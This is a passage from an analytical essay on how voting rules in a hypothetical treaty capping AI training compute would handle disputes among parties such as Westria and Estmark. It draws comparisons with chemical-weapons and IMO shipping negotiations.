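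Pellan is legally bound in every case. The treaty authorizes the parties to set a new limit, and the halving is part of the text that Pellan ratified. Pellan would probably comply, since nobody there trains models near the limit.

But that makes Pellan's objection odd, and a delegate should find out the reason. Pellan may want something the others can easily give, such as access to chips. It may also be acting for a larger state. CBW Events reported that in April 2019 Russia objected to one of the chemical council's two decisions on new nerve agents, and Burundi objected to the other on the same day. That may have been a coincidence. If Pellan repeated Westria's old arguments while Westria stayed silent, though, the dispute would be more serious than the 19 to 1 vote suggests.

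The 2019 case also had signs of a settlement. Russia circulated changes to its proposal, and the United States and Britain publicly welcomed them, before the chair adopted both proposals with one strike of the gavel.

Russia's objection still delayed the decision by more than seven months. Under the model clause, an objector that waited until the 90th day could delay a vote until day 104. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, effective compute would grow by about 37% over those 104 days. The 90-day rule is therefore better suited to technical definitions than to the limit.

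### A leading power loses the vote

In the second dispute, the inspectors give the same advice, but Westria votes against the cut and Estmark votes for it. Abstentions do not count, so the share in favour is

15 ÷ (15 + 3) ≈ 83%

The cut passes under the two-thirds rule because it needs 12 of the 18 votes cast and gets 15. It would still pass if abstentions counted, with 15 of 20, or 75%. The 90-day rule gives the same result, but later.

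The leading-power rule also requires a majority of the two leading powers. One vote is only half, so both must vote yes. Estmark's vote alone is therefore not enough, and each power has a veto.

That veto would disappear if the parties recognised a third leading power, because two of the three would then be a majority. Drafters who want the veto to last should give it to each leading power by name.

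They also need to decide what an abstention means. UNEP's *The London Amendment (1990)* to the ozone treaty requires a majority only of each group's members "present and voting". With that wording, Westria could abstain and let the cut pass by 15 to 2, since Estmark would be the only leading power voting. Abstaining would suit a government that disliked the cut but did not want to be blamed for stopping it. The cut would also pass if Westria's delegate missed the meeting.

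If the cut passes over Westria's opposition, it legally binds Westria. Whether Westria would comply probably depends on its plans. If its companies had no training runs planned between the new limit and the old one, it might protest but obey. If they had already built the data centres for such a run, it would more likely ignore the decision or give notice to leave. Strict consensus and the leading-power rule avoid that confrontation, but the limit then falls only to 5 × 10²⁴, 50% higher than most parties wanted. That limit would also legally bind Westria, which would be more likely to respect it because its legislature had approved the halving in advance.

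The 2026 shipping talks show what a delegate might notice before such a vote. In February Marco Sylvester, an American transport official, warned that the International Maritime Organization's future was in danger if it took decisions without "explicit acceptance", according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Will Stick With the IMO* (2026). In March the United States asked the organisation to drop its climate framework. A group of oil-producing countries insisted that any framework needed consensus, according to the National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026), although the organisation's rules allow a vote.

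The US State Department also stressed that some of its partners represented a large share of the world's shipping tonnage (Schuler, 2026, *IMO Climate Talks Stay Alive as Carbon Plan Survives U.S. Pushback*). Tonnage counts when governments object to a shipping rule, but the invented agreement gives states no votes for their AI chips. If Westria's delegate kept mentioning Westria's share of the chips, that would be a warning that Westria might not accept the result.

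A delegate should also count how many votes Westria needs to change. A two-thirds majority requires at least two yes votes for every no. Westria could defeat the cut by turning four supporters into opponents, which would make the vote 11 to 7. It could also win over both abstainers and two supporters, which would make it 13 to 7. If it could only persuade supporters to abstain, it would need ten of them. The delegate should watch for governments that suddenly ask for more study during the 14 days of talks.

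Supporters may also back down. At the shipping talks in spring 2026, delegates chose to keep negotiating rather than force a vote. By September, observers thought at least two-thirds of states supported a central system for pricing emissions, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Concludes Next Round of Net-Zero Discussions Still Divided* (2026). Yet in early December members approved a text that weakened the measures they had agreed in 2025, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026). On 4 December they postponed the framework's adoption for a second time. In *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026), the World Resources Institute attributes the delay to differences with a handful of countries and expects discussions to continue in 2027.

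Those who supported the general approach would not necessarily have supported the final text, so the framework might have lost a vote. But the talks suggest that a majority may hesitate to outvote a great power even when the rules allow it. The model clause would help by scheduling the vote automatically, though 15 hesitant supporters could still postpone it.

### A leading power rejects a finding against it

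In the third dispute, Estmark accuses Westria of training a model with 4 × 10²⁵ operations, four times the limit. The specialists agree, but Westria rejects their report. Of the other 19 parties, 12 accept the finding, six reject it and one abstains.

| Who may vote | Yes | No | Share in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 12 | 7 | 63.2% | No finding |
| Everyone except Westria | 12 | 6 | 66.7% | Breach found |
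| Everyone except Westria and Estmark | 11 | 6 | 64.7% | No finding |

Under the two-thirds rule, the finding narrowly passes if Westria is excluded from the vote. It would fail again if the drafters also excluded the accuser, as the chemical convention does when its council votes on blocking a challenge inspection. Under strict consensus, excluding Westria makes no difference, because any of its six friends can still object.

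The leading-power rule works badly here. Without Westria, Estmark is the only leading power left, so it can block any finding. Estmark made this accusation, but if a smaller party made the next one, Estmark might protect Westria in return for a trade deal. The 90-day rule is also too slow. A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at half speed could complete a run of this size in a little over nine days, so Westria could repeat it nine times before the objection period ended.

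A finding would bind Westria in law and suspend its vote. Westria would probably not accept it, at least in public. If it still valued Estmark's restraint, it might quietly stop the training runs while calling the finding political. But under the leading-power rule, Westria would lose its veto over the limit along with its vote. Estmark and enough of the others could then cut the limit as far as they liked, which would give Westria a strong reason to leave. The drafters could avoid this by freezing the limit, apart from the yearly halving, while a leading power's vote is suspended.

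Without a finding, the original limit still binds Westria, and Estmark could respond on the basis of its own intelligence.

The earliest warning would probably be a refusal to let the specialists in. In its 2020 decision on Syria, quoted by the security news site HSToday, the chemical weapons council expressed deep concern that the government had not given investigators access. Another sign would be Westria questioning the parties' authority to judge the case before discussing any evidence. Delegates at OPCW conferences have to settle such a challenge before they can vote on the proposal itself, so raising one also delays the vote.

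The close vote exposes a weakness in paragraph 5. The clause would work better if the specialists' finding stood unless two-thirds of the other parties voted to reject it. Westria's six friends could not then reject the finding, whether or not Westria and Estmark voted. But a party wrongly found in breach would need far more allies to overturn the finding, and choosing the specialists could become as contentious as choosing the trade judges.
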